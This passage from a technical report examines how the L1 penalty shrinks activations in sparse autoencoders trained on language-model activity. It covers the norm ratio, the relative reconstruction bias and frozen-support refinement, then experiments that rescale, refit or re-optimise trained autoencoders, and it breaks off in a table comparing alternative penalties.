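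Soft thresholding under the L1 penalty also subtracts a constant, t = λ/2, but squared error alone can favour a positive threshold. In this example, if any activation without the feature counts as an error and the gain is fixed at 1, squared error is smallest at a threshold of about 0.28, so every genuine activation is reduced by 0.28 even without a penalty. If the feature is present on only 1% of inputs, false activations matter far more and the best threshold rises to about 1.9, which removes nearly all of a typical genuine reading. Allowing the gain to vary would recover some of it.

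Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, had already observed negative offsets in autoencoders with other kinds of regularisation. Some were trained to undo corruption of their inputs, and others to respond little to small changes in the input. They traced the offsets to the same double role of selecting units and representing strengths, and concluded that training needs negative offsets but the resulting code is better without them. After training one autoencoder on small photographs, they replaced its usual activation function with a ReLU without an offset, and a simple classifier using the new activations recognised the pictures' contents much more accurately. Dropping the offset from an SAE would make far more latents active, so SAE designers instead use an activation function that jumps from zero to the full reading at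 the threshold.

### Partial absorption

Suppose one latent represents words beginning with S and another represents the word "short". Because "short" always begins with S, the specific latent's decoder direction can include some of the general feature's direction, which leaves less for the general latent to contribute. Researchers call this feature absorption if the general latent does not activate on "short", and partial absorption if it still activates, but weakly.

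Suppose the general and specific features have perpendicular directions u and v, both with strength 1. If the specific latent has decoder direction 0.6u + 0.8v, it needs an activation of 1.25 to supply all of v. This also supplies 0.75 of u, so the general latent only has to add 0.25. The general latent still has an activation of 1 on other words beginning with S. The reconstruction is exact in both cases, so this kind of low activation doesn't change the squared error or the reconstruction's length.

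The general latent can produce both activations if its encoder weights are u − 0.75v, because the specific feature then suppresses it. With tied weights and a decoder direction of u, the specific feature could not suppress it, and its activation would be 1 on "short" too.

Variation in the general feature's strength explains why absorption can stop partway. A latent can add to the reconstruction along its direction but cannot subtract from it. If the specific latent supplied the general feature's full average strength, the reconstruction would contain too much of u whenever the feature was weaker than average. The specific latent can mostly avoid this excess by supplying only the amount that is nearly always present, leaving the general latent to supply the rest. The general latent's activation then exaggerates changes in the feature's strength. In the example, when the feature's strength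 on "short" drops by 10%, from 1 to 0.9, the general latent's activation drops by 40%, from 0.25 to 0.15. It reaches zero when the feature's strength falls to 0.75.

Partial absorption can exist without a penalty, but squared error alone does not favour it, because separate latents reconstruct these inputs equally well. The L1 penalty does favour it. On every occurrence of "short", the activations of separate latents add up to 2 and those of the partly absorbed pair add up to 1.5, so partial absorption reduces the penalty by 0.5λ.

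### What a different penalty could repair

No penalty can recover strengths that cancelled in the input. Where an encoder loses more than the cancellation did, as with the three features at 120°, a better inference method would help more than a new penalty. A penalty also cannot directly correct regression dilution, because the lower slope minimises the squared error. It could reduce the dilution only indirectly, by leading training to a dictionary and encoder with less cross-talk.

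A different penalty can remove only the part of the ReLU's offset that comes from penalising large activations. The part that suppresses interference remains as long as the same number sets both the threshold and the zero point from which activations are measured, so removing it requires a different activation function.

Changing the penalty can affect partial absorption, but not always for the better. A fixed penalty per active latent would remove the incentive for partial absorption, since two latents are active on "short" whether or not partial absorption occurs. But the same penalty favours full absorption, which needs only one active latent, and the general latent's activation would then fall from 0.25 to zero.

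## Measurements of shrinkage in trained autoencoders

Nobody knows the true strengths of the features in a language model, so researchers cannot check activations against them and must measure shrinkage indirectly. The simplest way is to compare the lengths of reconstructions and inputs. A better way is to find the overall rescaling that would most improve the reconstructions. The most direct way is to re-optimise the activations and see whether they rise.

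### The norm ratio

The norm ratio is the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the input, averaged over inputs:

norm ratio = E[‖x̂‖ / ‖x‖],

where E[·] stands for the average. An L1 penalty makes reconstructions too short, so a ratio below 1 looks like evidence of shrinkage.

Wright and Sharkey used this ratio in February 2024. They trained one autoencoder on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. Each autoencoder had 2,048 latents and was trained with λ of about 1. The last column below, added for this report, gives the share of the input's squared length that an autoencoder without any bias would have to fail to reconstruct to produce the same ratio.

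| Layer | L0 | Norm ratio | Missing share that gives this ratio without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.89 | 21% |
| 2 | 17 | 0.87 | 25% |
| 3 | 46 | 0.84 | 29% |
| 4 | 39 | 0.86 | 26% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.87 | 25% |
| 6 | 81 | 0.995 | 1% |

An unbiased autoencoder has a ratio below 1 because its reconstructions point in slightly the wrong direction. Suppose that x̂ makes an angle θ with x and that we can choose its length ℓ. The squared error is

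ℓ² − 2ℓ‖x‖ cos θ + ‖x‖²,

which is smallest at ℓ = ‖x‖ cos θ. Making x̂ as long as x would overshoot, because part of the added length points away from x. At the best length, the missing share of the squared length is sin²θ. If that share is 20%, the angle is about 27° and the norm ratio is √0.8, or 0.89, without any shrinkage.

Ratios of 0.84 to 0.89 are therefore weak evidence about the penalty's effect. When Wright and Sharkey refitted the decoders without the penalty, the ratios in the first five layers rose only to 0.92 to 0.98. This suggests much of the original shortfall had another cause.

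Chaudhry and colleagues report a larger effect on layer 3 of the same model. With L0 near 22, a plain L1 autoencoder lost about 25% of the input's magnitude. They measure shrinkage as E‖x̂‖₁ / E‖x‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. This is also a norm ratio, but it uses a different measure of length. It doesn't include latent activations, so the 25% is not an average loss per latent.

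They also trained TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and do not penalise their size. With 128 active latents, the TopK autoencoder explained 90.4% of the variance and had a ratio of 0.954. The square root of 0.904 is 0.951, so imperfect reconstruction accounts for the whole shortfall, through the angle between the input and its reconstruction.

The same reasoning gives a rough correction for the L1 result. TopK autoencoders explained 68% of the variance with 16 active latents and 76% with 32. An unbiased autoencoder that explained about 72%, midway between these two, would have a ratio near 0.85. The L1 autoencoder's ratio of 0.75 is about 12% below that. If its reconstructions pointed in worse directions than those of TopK, the penalty is responsible for only part of this 12% gap.

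The norm ratio can also understate shrinkage, because every reconstruction includes the shared offset b, which is not penalised. Suppose b has length 3, and the latents should add a perpendicular part of length 1 but add only 0.8. The latents have lost 20%, but the norm ratio is √(9.64/10), or 0.98. Synthetic data from Chaudhry and colleagues include an extreme case, in which all the feature directions share a strong common component and the data therefore have a large constant part. A TopK autoencoder explained only 47% of the variance in these data, yet its norm ratio was 0.996.

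This may have happened in the last layer of Pythia-70m. Refitting the decoder without the penalty reduced that layer's squared error by 12%, at least as much as in any other layer, even though its ratio of 0.995 was close to that of a perfect autoencoder.

### The relative reconstruction bias

Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a measure that would leave out the shortening that an imperfect direction calls for. Their relative reconstruction bias, γ, is the number by which one should divide all reconstructions to minimise the squared error. To find it, write s for 1/γ and expand the average error after rescaling:

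E‖s x̂ − x‖² = s²R − 2s E[x̂ · x] + X,

where R = E‖x̂‖² and X = E‖x‖². The derivative with respect to s is zero at s = E[x̂ · x]/R, so

γ = R / E[x̂ · x].

Training code seldom records the inner product x̂ · x, but it usually records the mean squared error M, which equals X + R − 2E[x̂ · x]. Substituting gives

γ = 2R / (X + R − M).

If X = 100, R = 64 and M = 20, the norm ratio is about 0.8, but γ is 128/144, or 0.89, because the angle accounts for part of the missing length. When the angle and the length ratio are the same on every input, γ is the norm ratio divided by cos θ. Multiplying these reconstructions by 1.125 would remove the bias but reduce the squared error only from 20 to 19, so a noticeable bias in length can contribute very little to the total error.

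γ isolates the penalty better than the norm ratio does. With b = 0, optimal activations satisfy x̂ · (x − x̂) = (λ/2) Σᵢ aᵢ on every input. A trained ReLU encoder satisfies the same equation on average, because training can scale all its activations up or down together by scaling its weights and offsets:

E[x̂ · (x − x̂)] = (λ/2)S,

where S is the average sum of activations. It follows that

1/γ = 1 + λS/(2R).

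When λ is zero and training has converged, γ is 1, even if regression dilution or a poor dictionary leaves a large reconstruction error. With λ = 1, S = 40 and R = 100, γ is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If a measured γ disagrees with this formula, training has probably not converged.

The experiments fit this account. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained L1 autoencoders with a range of λ on the neurons of GELU-1L, a language model with one layer. All the L1 autoencoders had γ below 1, and γ fell further as λ rose and L0 dropped. Gated autoencoders, which apply the sparsity penalty only to the choice of active latents, had γ close to 1. The same contrast appeared in Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. (The coefficients in these experiments are not λ as defined here. The squared error is divided by the number of dimensions and, for the L1 autoencoders, also by the average input length,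 so a coefficient has to be multiplied by both to give λ.)

The size of the bias varies widely between models. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) measured γ in autoencoders trained on two small language models that predict moves in board games, and found values of about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello. The paper suggests that differences between the models or their data may be responsible. Given the formula for 1/γ, a simple possibility is that λ was larger relative to the typical activation in the Othello model. The paper also found erratic values of γ when L0 was close to zero. This is expected, because R and E[x̂ · x] are then both close to zero, and γ is their ratio.

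### The correction to γ

The first version of the gated-autoencoder paper contained an error in the formula for γ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Sam Marks with finding it. Marks tested the formula on an input of 1 reconstructed as 1/2. In this case γ should be 1/2, but the printed formula gave 1/√3, or about 0.58.

In the public exchange that followed, the team explained that they had used the error left after the best rescaling in place of the error of the original reconstruction. This gives γ = √(R/(X − M)), which does equal 1/√3 in Marks's example. The two formulas agree when γ is 1 and differ little when it is close to 1. With X = 100, R = 64 and M = 20, the mistaken formula gives 0.894 and the correct one 0.889. The team corrected the equations and redrew the graph for GELU-1L, and the conclusion did not change.

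Marks also raised a deeper problem with the first version's definition of γ. It rescaled the input to match the reconstruction, and treated this as equivalent to rescaling the reconstruction to match the input. The best scaling factors in the two cases are not reciprocals unless the vectors are parallel. When two vectors of equal length point in different directions, shrinking either one brings it closer to the other. Marks therefore wondered whether the usual measures reflected a real effect, and why the gated autoencoders showed no shrinkage although they reconstructed imperfectly.

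An unbiased autoencoder that misses 20% of the squared length has a norm ratio of about 0.89. The multiple of the input that best matches the reconstruction is E[x̂ · x]/X, which is 0.8, and the multiple of the reconstruction that best matches the input is 1. Only the last measure is 1, the correct value for no bias, and the team replied that this was the definition they had intended. They had chosen it over the norm ratio because they expected the norm ratio of a gated autoencoder to be below 1 as well.

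*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains autoencoders on text from a single domain, uses the corrected definition but still describes γ as the extent to which the decoder underestimates the length of the input. These are different quantities, because an autoencoder with γ = 1 also underestimates that length unless its reconstructions are perfect.

### What γ leaves out

Because γ is calculated from squared lengths, strong features dominate it. With λ = 1, features of strength 10 and 0.6 have activations of 9.5 and 0.1. If their directions are at right angles, γ is 90.26/95.06, or 0.95. The weak feature loses a much larger share of its strength, but this has almost no effect on γ.

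A feature that the penalty has silenced completely has no effect on γ. If a third feature, at right angles to the other two, had strength 0.4, its activation would be zero. It would add to the squared error but not to R or to x̂ · x, so γ would stay at 0.95. γ also does not measure partial absorption, which can leave the reconstruction exact.

The offset b distorts γ in the same way as it distorts the norm ratio. In the earlier example, where the latents supplied 0.8 instead of 1, γ is 9.64/9.8, or 0.98. Subtracting b from both x and x̂ before computing γ gives the correct value, 0.8. The formula for 1/γ then also holds when b is not zero, provided that R is computed from x̂ − b.

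### Frozen-support refinement

Frozen-support refinement works on the activations, whereas the two earlier measures describe whole reconstructions. Gao and colleagues introduced it for these autoencoders, though statisticians had long used similar procedures. The relaxed Lasso, for example, uses an L1 penalty to select predictors and then weakens or removes the penalty when estimating their weights.

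The test first runs the encoder on an input and records the support A, the set of active latents. It then keeps the support and the decoder fixed, discards the penalty, and looks for the activations aᵢ ≥ 0 that minimise

‖x − b − Σ_{i∈A} aᵢdᵢ‖².

Gao and colleagues refine the activations by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the reconstruction error and then sets any negative activation to zero. If the L1 penalty had lowered the original activations, the refined ones should be higher on average.

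When a code minimises the L1 loss exactly, refinement reverses the shrinkage that the theory predicts, as long as every refined activation stays positive. In the earlier example of two overlapping features of strength 2, refinement raises both activations from 1.67 to 2 when the features' cosine is 0.5, and from 1 to 2 when it is −0.5.

Refinement also corrects some encoder errors unrelated to the penalty, so the test needs a control autoencoder with a similar encoder but no penalty on magnitude. Gao and colleagues compared ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty to TopK autoencoders. Refinement tended to raise the activations of the ReLU autoencoders. In the TopK autoencoders, the changes were smaller and showed no tendency in either direction.

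In both kinds of autoencoder, refinement noticeably reduced the squared error and improved the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activity. But it closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. Refinement doesn't change which latents the ReLU autoencoders activate or which decoder directions they learned, so the rest of the gap must come from these.

The support must stay fixed here, because otherwise a change in the activations could reflect a different choice of latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a related experiment without this restriction, replacing the encoder with a search algorithm that chose both the latents and their activations. That is a good way to compare dictionaries, but it doesn't separate the two effects.

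### A replication with known features

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a toy network that compresses 32 synthetic features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was absent 95% of the time and otherwise had a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The training loss weighted some features more than others, and the network dropped the ten least important and represented the other 22 well.

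Bal then trained L1 and TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's 8-dimensional activity, using three random seeds for each setting. For the refinement test, Bal matched an L1 autoencoder with λ = 0.1 to a TopK autoencoder with four active latents, and refined the activations on 5,000 new inputs:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Change in mean activation of active latents | Reduction in squared error |
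|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

A rise of 22.5% means that the original activations were on average about 18% below the refined ones. This is plausible. If the active directions were at right angles, each latent would lose λ/2, or 0.05, which is 22.5% of an activation of 0.22. Activations of that size would be unsurprising in a network where feature strengths are at most about 1 and an average of four latents share one or two features.

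The change in average activation is better evidence of shrinkage than the 91.2%, which Bal also treats as evidence. Refinement removed almost two thirds of the TopK autoencoder's error without changing its average activation, so most of that improvement must come from raising some activations and lowering others to suit each input. The same kind of correction presumably accounts for some of the L1 autoencoder's improvement.

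The 91.2% figure also depends on the network's small size. Four adjustable activations can fit much of a vector with eight components but could fit far less of one with several hundred, which may be why Gao and colleagues found that refinement closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. In the toy network, applying the percentages to the average errors of the two kinds of autoencoder would give L1 the lower error, at roughly 0.0013 against 0.0037 for TopK.

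Knowing the features is of limited help, because refinement finds the activations that best reconstruct the input from the learned directions, which may differ from the true strengths. On average, the L1 autoencoders at this setting had a closely matching decoder direction for only 77% of the 22 features, compared with 100% for TopK. If no latent points in a feature's direction, no refined activation estimates that feature's strength.

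### What refinement leaves out

Refinement cannot reactivate a latent that the penalty has set to zero, because that latent is not in the support. The average therefore excludes the features that the penalty affects most.

False activations can also conceal shrinkage. In the earlier example of a one-round encoder, a single feature of strength 2 produced activations of 1.5 and 0.5, and the second was false. Refinement changes them to 2 and 0. The total is 2 before and after, so comparing totals would miss that the first activation was 25% too low.

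The measured increase also depends on how results are averaged. For the features with strengths 10 and 0.6, refinement raises the activations from 9.5 and 0.1 to 10 and 0.6. The total rises by 10%, but the average of the two percentage increases is about 250%. Both figures are correct, but the total mostly reflects the strong latent and the average mostly reflects the weak one. Reporting each latent separately avoids having to choose between them.

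Refined activations are as unstable as the L1 optimum when active decoder directions are nearly parallel. The sum of the activations in such a group of latents is more reliable than the individual activations.

### Choosing a measure

By all the measures, L1 autoencoders produce values that are too low. Comparison with autoencoders that do not penalise magnitude links this to the penalty, since γ is close to 1 for gated autoencoders and refinement leaves the average activation of TopK autoencoders unchanged. The norm ratio does not support this link, because it is below 1 for TopK autoencoders too.

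The measurements come from different models, penalties and levels of sparsity, so they do not give one typical figure for shrinkage. They include the 18% in Bal's toy network, the 12% or less that remains of the loss in Pythia-70m after the rough correction for the angle, and the values of γ between 0.80 and 0.98 for board games. Because shrinkage grows with λ, a figure means little without the L0 at which it was measured.

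γ is the obvious choice for monitoring training because it takes almost no compute, and subtracting b first prevents a large constant part of the data from masking the bias. One can also estimate γ from a published norm ratio r if the share u of the squared length that the reconstruction misses is known, using γ ≈ 2r²/(r² + 1 − u).

An autoencoder can have γ near 1 because its strongest latents are nearly right, even though refinement increases the activations of its weak latents severalfold. Anyone who uses individual activations as measurements should therefore also run frozen-support refinement on new data and examine the results for each latent, with a TopK autoencoder of the same L0 as a control.

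## Experiments that rescale or refit a trained autoencoder

If the L1 penalty's only harm were to make activations too low, raising them after training would make an L1 autoencoder as good as one trained without penalising magnitude. Rescaling or refitting a trained autoencoder therefore tests whether low activations are the only problem, as well as offering a way to fix them. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers have long selected predictors with an L1 penalty and then estimated their weights without it.

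### Selecting with a penalty, refitting without it

Nicolai Meinshausen proposed the relaxed Lasso, a method of this kind, in 2007. RDocumentation's *relaxo* (2012), the page for his software, notes that the method often gives sparser models that predict about as well as the Lasso or slightly better. A heavy penalty at the selection step can remove irrelevant predictors without shrinking the relevant ones.

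Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, use a simpler version, which averages the Lasso weights with the least-squares weights for the same predictors. Written for activations, with w between 0 and 1, it gives

a = â − w(λ/2) G⁻¹**1**.

Setting w to 1 gives the Lasso, and setting it to 0 removes the shrinkage. In simulations by Hastie and colleagues, this method performed best overall. It predicted about as well as the Lasso when the data were noisy, and about as well as subset selection when the signal was strong. They consider it rare for a regression on noisy observational data to explain half of the variance. SAEs usually explain more than that, so they are probably closer to the strong-signal case, in which shrinkage does more harm than good.

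*Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (Belloni and Chernozhukov, 2010) proves that refitting with least squares after the Lasso converges at least as fast as the Lasso, and with less bias, even if the Lasso has missed some relevant predictors. The missed predictors have small weights, so leaving them out adds little error. But refitting also raises the weights of irrelevant predictors that the Lasso kept. In simulations with 500 predictors, of which five mattered, plain refitting clearly beat the Lasso at intermediate signal strengths. When the signal was strong, discarding the smallest weights before refitting worked better.

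An autoencoder produces a new list of activations for every input. Frozen-support refinement treats each list as the weights of a separate regression and refits it by solving an optimisation problem for that input. Wright and Sharkey instead adjusted the autoencoder's own parameters once, which takes much less compute.

### A scale factor for each latent

Wright and Sharkey gave each latent in their six L1 autoencoders for Pythia-70m a scale factor sᵢ, so that the decoder received sᵢfᵢ instead of fᵢ. They then trained the scale factors on 100 million tokens without the sparsity penalty, either alone or together with some of the original parameters. As a control, they continued training the original autoencoders with the penalty on the same number of tokens.

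They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the language model's average loss at predicting the next token. The perplexity gap is the amount by which perplexity rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activity. Averaged over the six layers, the results were:

| Parameters trained | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original ones, with the penalty (control) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
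| Scale factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scale factors and shared offset b | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scale factors, b and decoder directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

None of these changes affected which latents were active, because a positive scale factor leaves zero activations at zero and this encoder does not subtract b from its input.

Three other variants also trained part of the encoder, and all of them drastically reduced sparsity. Training the encoder's offsets was enough to cause this, even with its weights frozen. Raising an offset to restore a lost λ/2 also lowers the latent's threshold by λ/2, so the latent starts to activate on weak interference. Without a penalty, the loss does not discourage these extra activations as long as they reduce the squared error even slightly.

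Scale factors alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement from refitting the whole decoder. Most of the squared error remained, but even fully correcting shrinkage may reduce that error only a little, as in the earlier example with γ = 0.89.

The effect on the language model was larger and varied between layers. Judging from the published averages, Pythia-70m's own perplexity on this text was about 40. In the first layer, refitting the decoder lowered the squared error by only 3%, but perplexity fell from 93.8 to 78.8, closing about 28% of the gap to the model's own perplexity. In the last layer, it fell from 73.2 to 61.3, closing about 35%, although the norm ratio hardly changed (0.995 before and 1.001 after). The model normalises the vector's length after the last layer, before making its prediction, so the improvement there must have come from a more accurate direction. Shrinkage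 can change a reconstruction's direction as well as its length, because weak features lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones.

Most norm ratios stayed below 1 after refitting. Wright and Sharkey suggest this may be because the encoder failed to activate some latents it should have, or made other errors, although any imperfect reconstruction would have this effect.

### Which latents needed the most correction

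The one-feature rule predicts that every latent loses λ/2, which is about 0.51 for these autoencoders. The factor needed to repair an activation a is then 1 + λ/(2a), so it should be larger for weak latents and should not depend on how often a latent is active. Wright and Sharkey checked this on the fifth layer, using the variant that refitted the whole decoder and leaving out latents that were almost dead. They compared each latent's correction with the logarithms of its average strength and its frequency:

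| | Correlation with strength | Correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Scale factor | −0.71 | 0.79 |
| Scale factor, other variable held fixed | −0.50 | 0.65 |
| Amount added to the average activation | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| Amount added, other variable held fixed | 0.38 | 0.65 |

The second and fourth rows give partial correlations, which remove the part of the relationship that the other variable can account for. They matter here because frequent latents tended to be weak. (The figures imply a correlation of about −0.58 between log strength and log frequency.)

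Stronger latents had smaller scale factors, as predicted. The amount added had almost no overall correlation with strength, which also fits a constant loss of λ/2. But among latents of equal frequency, stronger ones gained more. Frequent latents needed larger corrections by either measure, which is the clearest disagreement with the theory.

Regression dilution cannot explain this, because it lowers rare latents the most and, as Wright and Sharkey point out, refitting the decoder does not undo it.

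The one-feature rule assumes that a latent's activations all have about the same size, and dropping this assumption suggests another explanation. Once training has converged, scaling a latent's activations up or down slightly must leave the training loss unchanged. If only that latent is then refitted without the penalty, its best scale factor is

sᵢ = 1 + (λ/2) E[fᵢ] / E[fᵢ²],

and its average activation on the inputs where it is active rises by λ/2 times the squared mean of those activations, divided by their mean square. This equals λ/2 only if the activations are all the same size. For example, let λ = 1 and suppose that a feature has strength 1 on half of its appearances and 3 on the rest. The activations are 0.5 and 2.5, the best scale factor is 1.23, and the repaired activations are 0.62 and 3.08. The weaker one is still too low, the stronger one is slightly too high, and the average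 has risen by 0.35 instead of 0.5.

How often a latent activates could affect its correction indirectly, though frequency does not appear in this formula. Wright and Sharkey expect accidental responses to nearby features to make up a larger share of a rare latent's activations than of a frequent one's. Mixing these weak activations with strong genuine ones would make the rare latent's activations vary more, so the formula would give it a smaller correction than an equally strong frequent latent. They do not report how much each latent's activations varied, so their results cannot confirm this.

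Incomplete training is another possible explanation. A rare latent contributes to few training steps, so its scale factor may not have moved far enough from its starting value. Most variants converged overall within 20 to 30 million tokens, but Wright and Sharkey recommend longer training for studying extremely rare latents. Overlap between latents could also matter, because the formula ignores simultaneous changes in other latents. If frequent latents tend to be active alongside others that point partly away from them, their activations would shrink by more than λ/2.

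Refitting also rotated the decoder directions. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.983, an angle of about 11°, and the directions of weak, frequent latents rotated the most. The L1 penalty could have caused this by pulling together the directions of features that often occur together. But a decoder trained with a frozen encoder also adapts to that encoder's errors, so the rotation does not isolate the penalty's effect.

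### Adding back λ/2

A simpler repair would be to add λ/2 to every active latent, without any training. This would correct the shrinkage exactly if the active decoder directions were at right angles and the encoder produced the optimal activations.

When directions overlap, the penalty lowers the activations by (λ/2)G⁻¹**1**, which differs between latents and between inputs. If two latents have directions with a cosine of 0.5, each activation is λ/3 too low, and adding λ/2 makes it λ/6 too high. If the cosine is −0.5, each activation is λ too low, and adding λ/2 corrects only half of the error. In the earlier example with three latents, the penalty had already made one activation 0.36λ too high, and adding λ/2 would increase that error to 0.86λ.

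The addition also strengthens false activations. In the earlier example, where λ = 1 and the cosine is 0.5, the encoder responds to a single feature of strength 2 with activations of 1.5 and 0.5, the second of which is false. Adding 0.5 to each gives 2 and 1. This corrects the first activation but doubles the false one, and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 1.

Frozen-support refinement gives the right activations in all of these examples, but it requires solving an optimisation problem for every input. Learning a scale and shift for each latent is a compromise that needs less computation. It corrects the average shrinkage without assuming that this shrinkage is λ/2.

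### Correcting the magnitudes alone

The error that remains after refitting may not come from the L1 penalty at all, because any autoencoder with few active latents makes some error. To measure how much of the penalty's damage a repair removes, researchers have to compare the repaired autoencoder with an equally sparse one whose magnitudes were never penalised.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared repaired L1 autoencoders with gated autoencoders on the one-layer model GELU-1L. They trained L1 autoencoders, froze them, and then learned a scale and a shift for each latent. The scale and shift affected only the activations of active latents, and the original encoder still determined which latents were active. The repaired autoencoder, which they call "baseline + rescale & shift", has the same architecture as a gated autoencoder of the same width, but its encoder and decoder directions come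 from L1 training.

Removing the shrinkage from a trained L1 autoencoder improved loss recovered only a little at a given L0 and left most of the gap to gated autoencoders. Low magnitudes therefore explain only a small part of the L1 autoencoders' disadvantage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated training also learns better encoder and decoder directions. They doubt that later fine-tuning can fully correct the L1 directions, because freeing all the parameters would reduce sparsity or interpretability.

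Barely active latents may be a simpler explanation for part of the remaining gap between L1 and gated autoencoders. L1 autoencoders tend to have many of these latents, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction, and the repaired autoencoders still have them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these weak activations might close some of the gap.

Other fine-tuning results also point to errors besides low magnitudes. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compares adjusting all of a trained autoencoder's weights with using rank-2 adapters, which can change a weight matrix in only two independent ways. The adapters achieved more than half of the improvement from adjusting all the weights, and the paper infers that much of the reconstruction error has a simple, easily correctable cause. Shrinkage is unlikely to be that cause, because a rank-2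 adapter cannot rescale the decoder directions. Even scaling them all by the same factor changes the matrix in far more than two independent ways.

### Replacing the encoder with an optimiser

In the rescale-and-shift experiment, the L1-trained encoder still determines which latents are active. Inference-time optimisation instead discards the encoder, keeps the dictionary, and searches for the best sparse combination of decoder directions for each input.

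Rajamanoharan and colleagues used gradient pursuit, which starts with no active latents, so all of x − b is unexplained. At each step it adds the latent whose decoder direction has the largest inner product with the unexplained part. It then adjusts the activations of all the chosen latents to reduce the squared error, sets any negative activations to zero and recalculates the unexplained part. The number of steps limits L0, so the algorithm needs no penalty on magnitude. It does not always find the best combination of latents, but an exact search is infeasible.

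This method takes more computation than the encoder because every step compares the unexplained part with the whole dictionary. Each comparison takes about as much arithmetic as running the encoder once, so a straightforward implementation needs at least 60 times the encoder's computation to choose 60 latents.

In earlier experiments on a one-layer model, the same team at Google DeepMind found that gradient pursuit gave clearly higher loss recovered than the original encoders at the same L0. It also consistently beat two fixes that needed less compute. One learned a scale to counter shrinkage, and the other kept the encoder's k strongest latents and re-optimised their activations. The second fix already corrects the magnitudes of the latents it keeps, so gradient pursuit's remaining advantage over it must come from selecting better latents.

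Using the same search algorithm for every dictionary also lets researchers compare the dictionaries themselves. The best L1 dictionary came from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 99, and it was better than dictionaries from much sparser autoencoders even when gradient pursuit could use only about 10 latents. A lighter penalty had apparently produced better decoder directions. Keeping only the k largest activations of the ordinary encoder led to a similar conclusion. These results suggest a simple precaution of training with a small λ and reducing L0 afterwards. However, the original L0 of 99 may be misleading because it includes many very weak activations.

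With gradient pursuit, gated dictionaries were slightly better than L1 dictionaries at most levels of sparsity. But the best L1 dictionary was about as good as the best gated one, which came from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 20. Replacing the encoder helped gated autoencoders less than L1 autoencoders, including those with a learned scale and shift. Much of the L1 autoencoders' disadvantage therefore seems to come from how their encoders choose latents, and damage to the dictionary matters most when the penalty is heavy.

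*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies gradient pursuit to larger autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. At an L0 near 60, gradient pursuit reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% while keeping the number of active latents on each input the same. The paper suggests that the algorithm may be correcting "easy" errors such as shrinkage. But Gemma Scope's autoencoders were trained with a penalty on the number of active latents, not on the size of their activations, so the improvement more likely comes from better inference.

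Re-optimising a trained autoencoder's activations helped only when its dictionary was good in experiments by Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026). In *Beyond SAEs*, they trained ReLU autoencoders on synthetic data with known features in 768 dimensions, then re-optimised the activations for each input with the decoder frozen. With 3,072 features, the learned directions were almost exactly right, and re-optimising raised the explained variance from 66% to 89%. The average correlation between activations and true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. Rescaling each latent could not have produced this increase, because correlations do not depend on scale. With 12,288 features, the directions were poor, and the explained variance fell from 27% to 25%. TopK autoencoders, which don't need an L1 penalty, also improved when their dictionaries were good, from 81% to 92% with 3,072 features, so part of the benefit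 does not come from correcting shrinkage.

It is unclear whether activations found by an optimiser are as meaningful as those from an encoder. Bricken and colleagues argued that a language model cannot run an iterative search, so it is unlikely to use features that only such a search can detect. A Google DeepMind team found that the two methods gave similar values where a latent was strongly active but nearly unrelated values where it was weakly active. The team inspected a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability.

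*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* gives some evidence that better inference doesn't have to make latents harder to interpret. It compares three methods on GPT-2, each with its own learned dictionary, and scores the latents by how well a language model's descriptions of them predict when they are active. Latents from an iterative optimiser scored about the same as those from a standard SAE, with a median near 0.6 out of 1. Latents from an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored 0.83. That encoder needs only one pass per input, so it avoids most of the computation that iterative optimisation requires.

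Refitting can also happen during training, before shrunken activations distort the dictionary. Choi and colleagues propose a method that uses an optimiser to select latents for each input with an L1 penalty, refits their activations without it, and only then updates the decoder. The method recovered the true directions and activations almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings, including those with 12,288 features. On real vision and language models, its dictionaries from different random seeds agreed 17.6% better than the average for six kinds of SAE. The method also discourages latents that are active together from having similar directions, so refitting may explain only part of these results.

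## Training with penalties that spare strong activations

Repairing an autoencoder after training still leaves it with the encoder and dictionary it learned under the L1 penalty. Another approach is to change the penalty so that it does little to lower strong activations during training.

### How the slope of a penalty sets the shrinkage

Let φ(a) be the penalty on a latent with activation a. For a single feature of strength g, the loss is (g − a)² + φ(a), and setting its derivative to zero gives

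a = g − φ′(a)/2,

where φ′ is the slope of φ. An active latent loses half the slope of the penalty at its own activation, which for L1 is always λ/2. A penalty that is steep near zero and then flattens can still switch off weak latents, but it takes little from strong ones.

The table gives the amount that an active latent loses under seven penalties when λ = 1:

| Penalty | φ(a) | Lost at a = 0.1 | Lost at a = 1 | Lost at a = 10 |
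|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SCAD | slope 1 up to 0.5, then falling to 0 at 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
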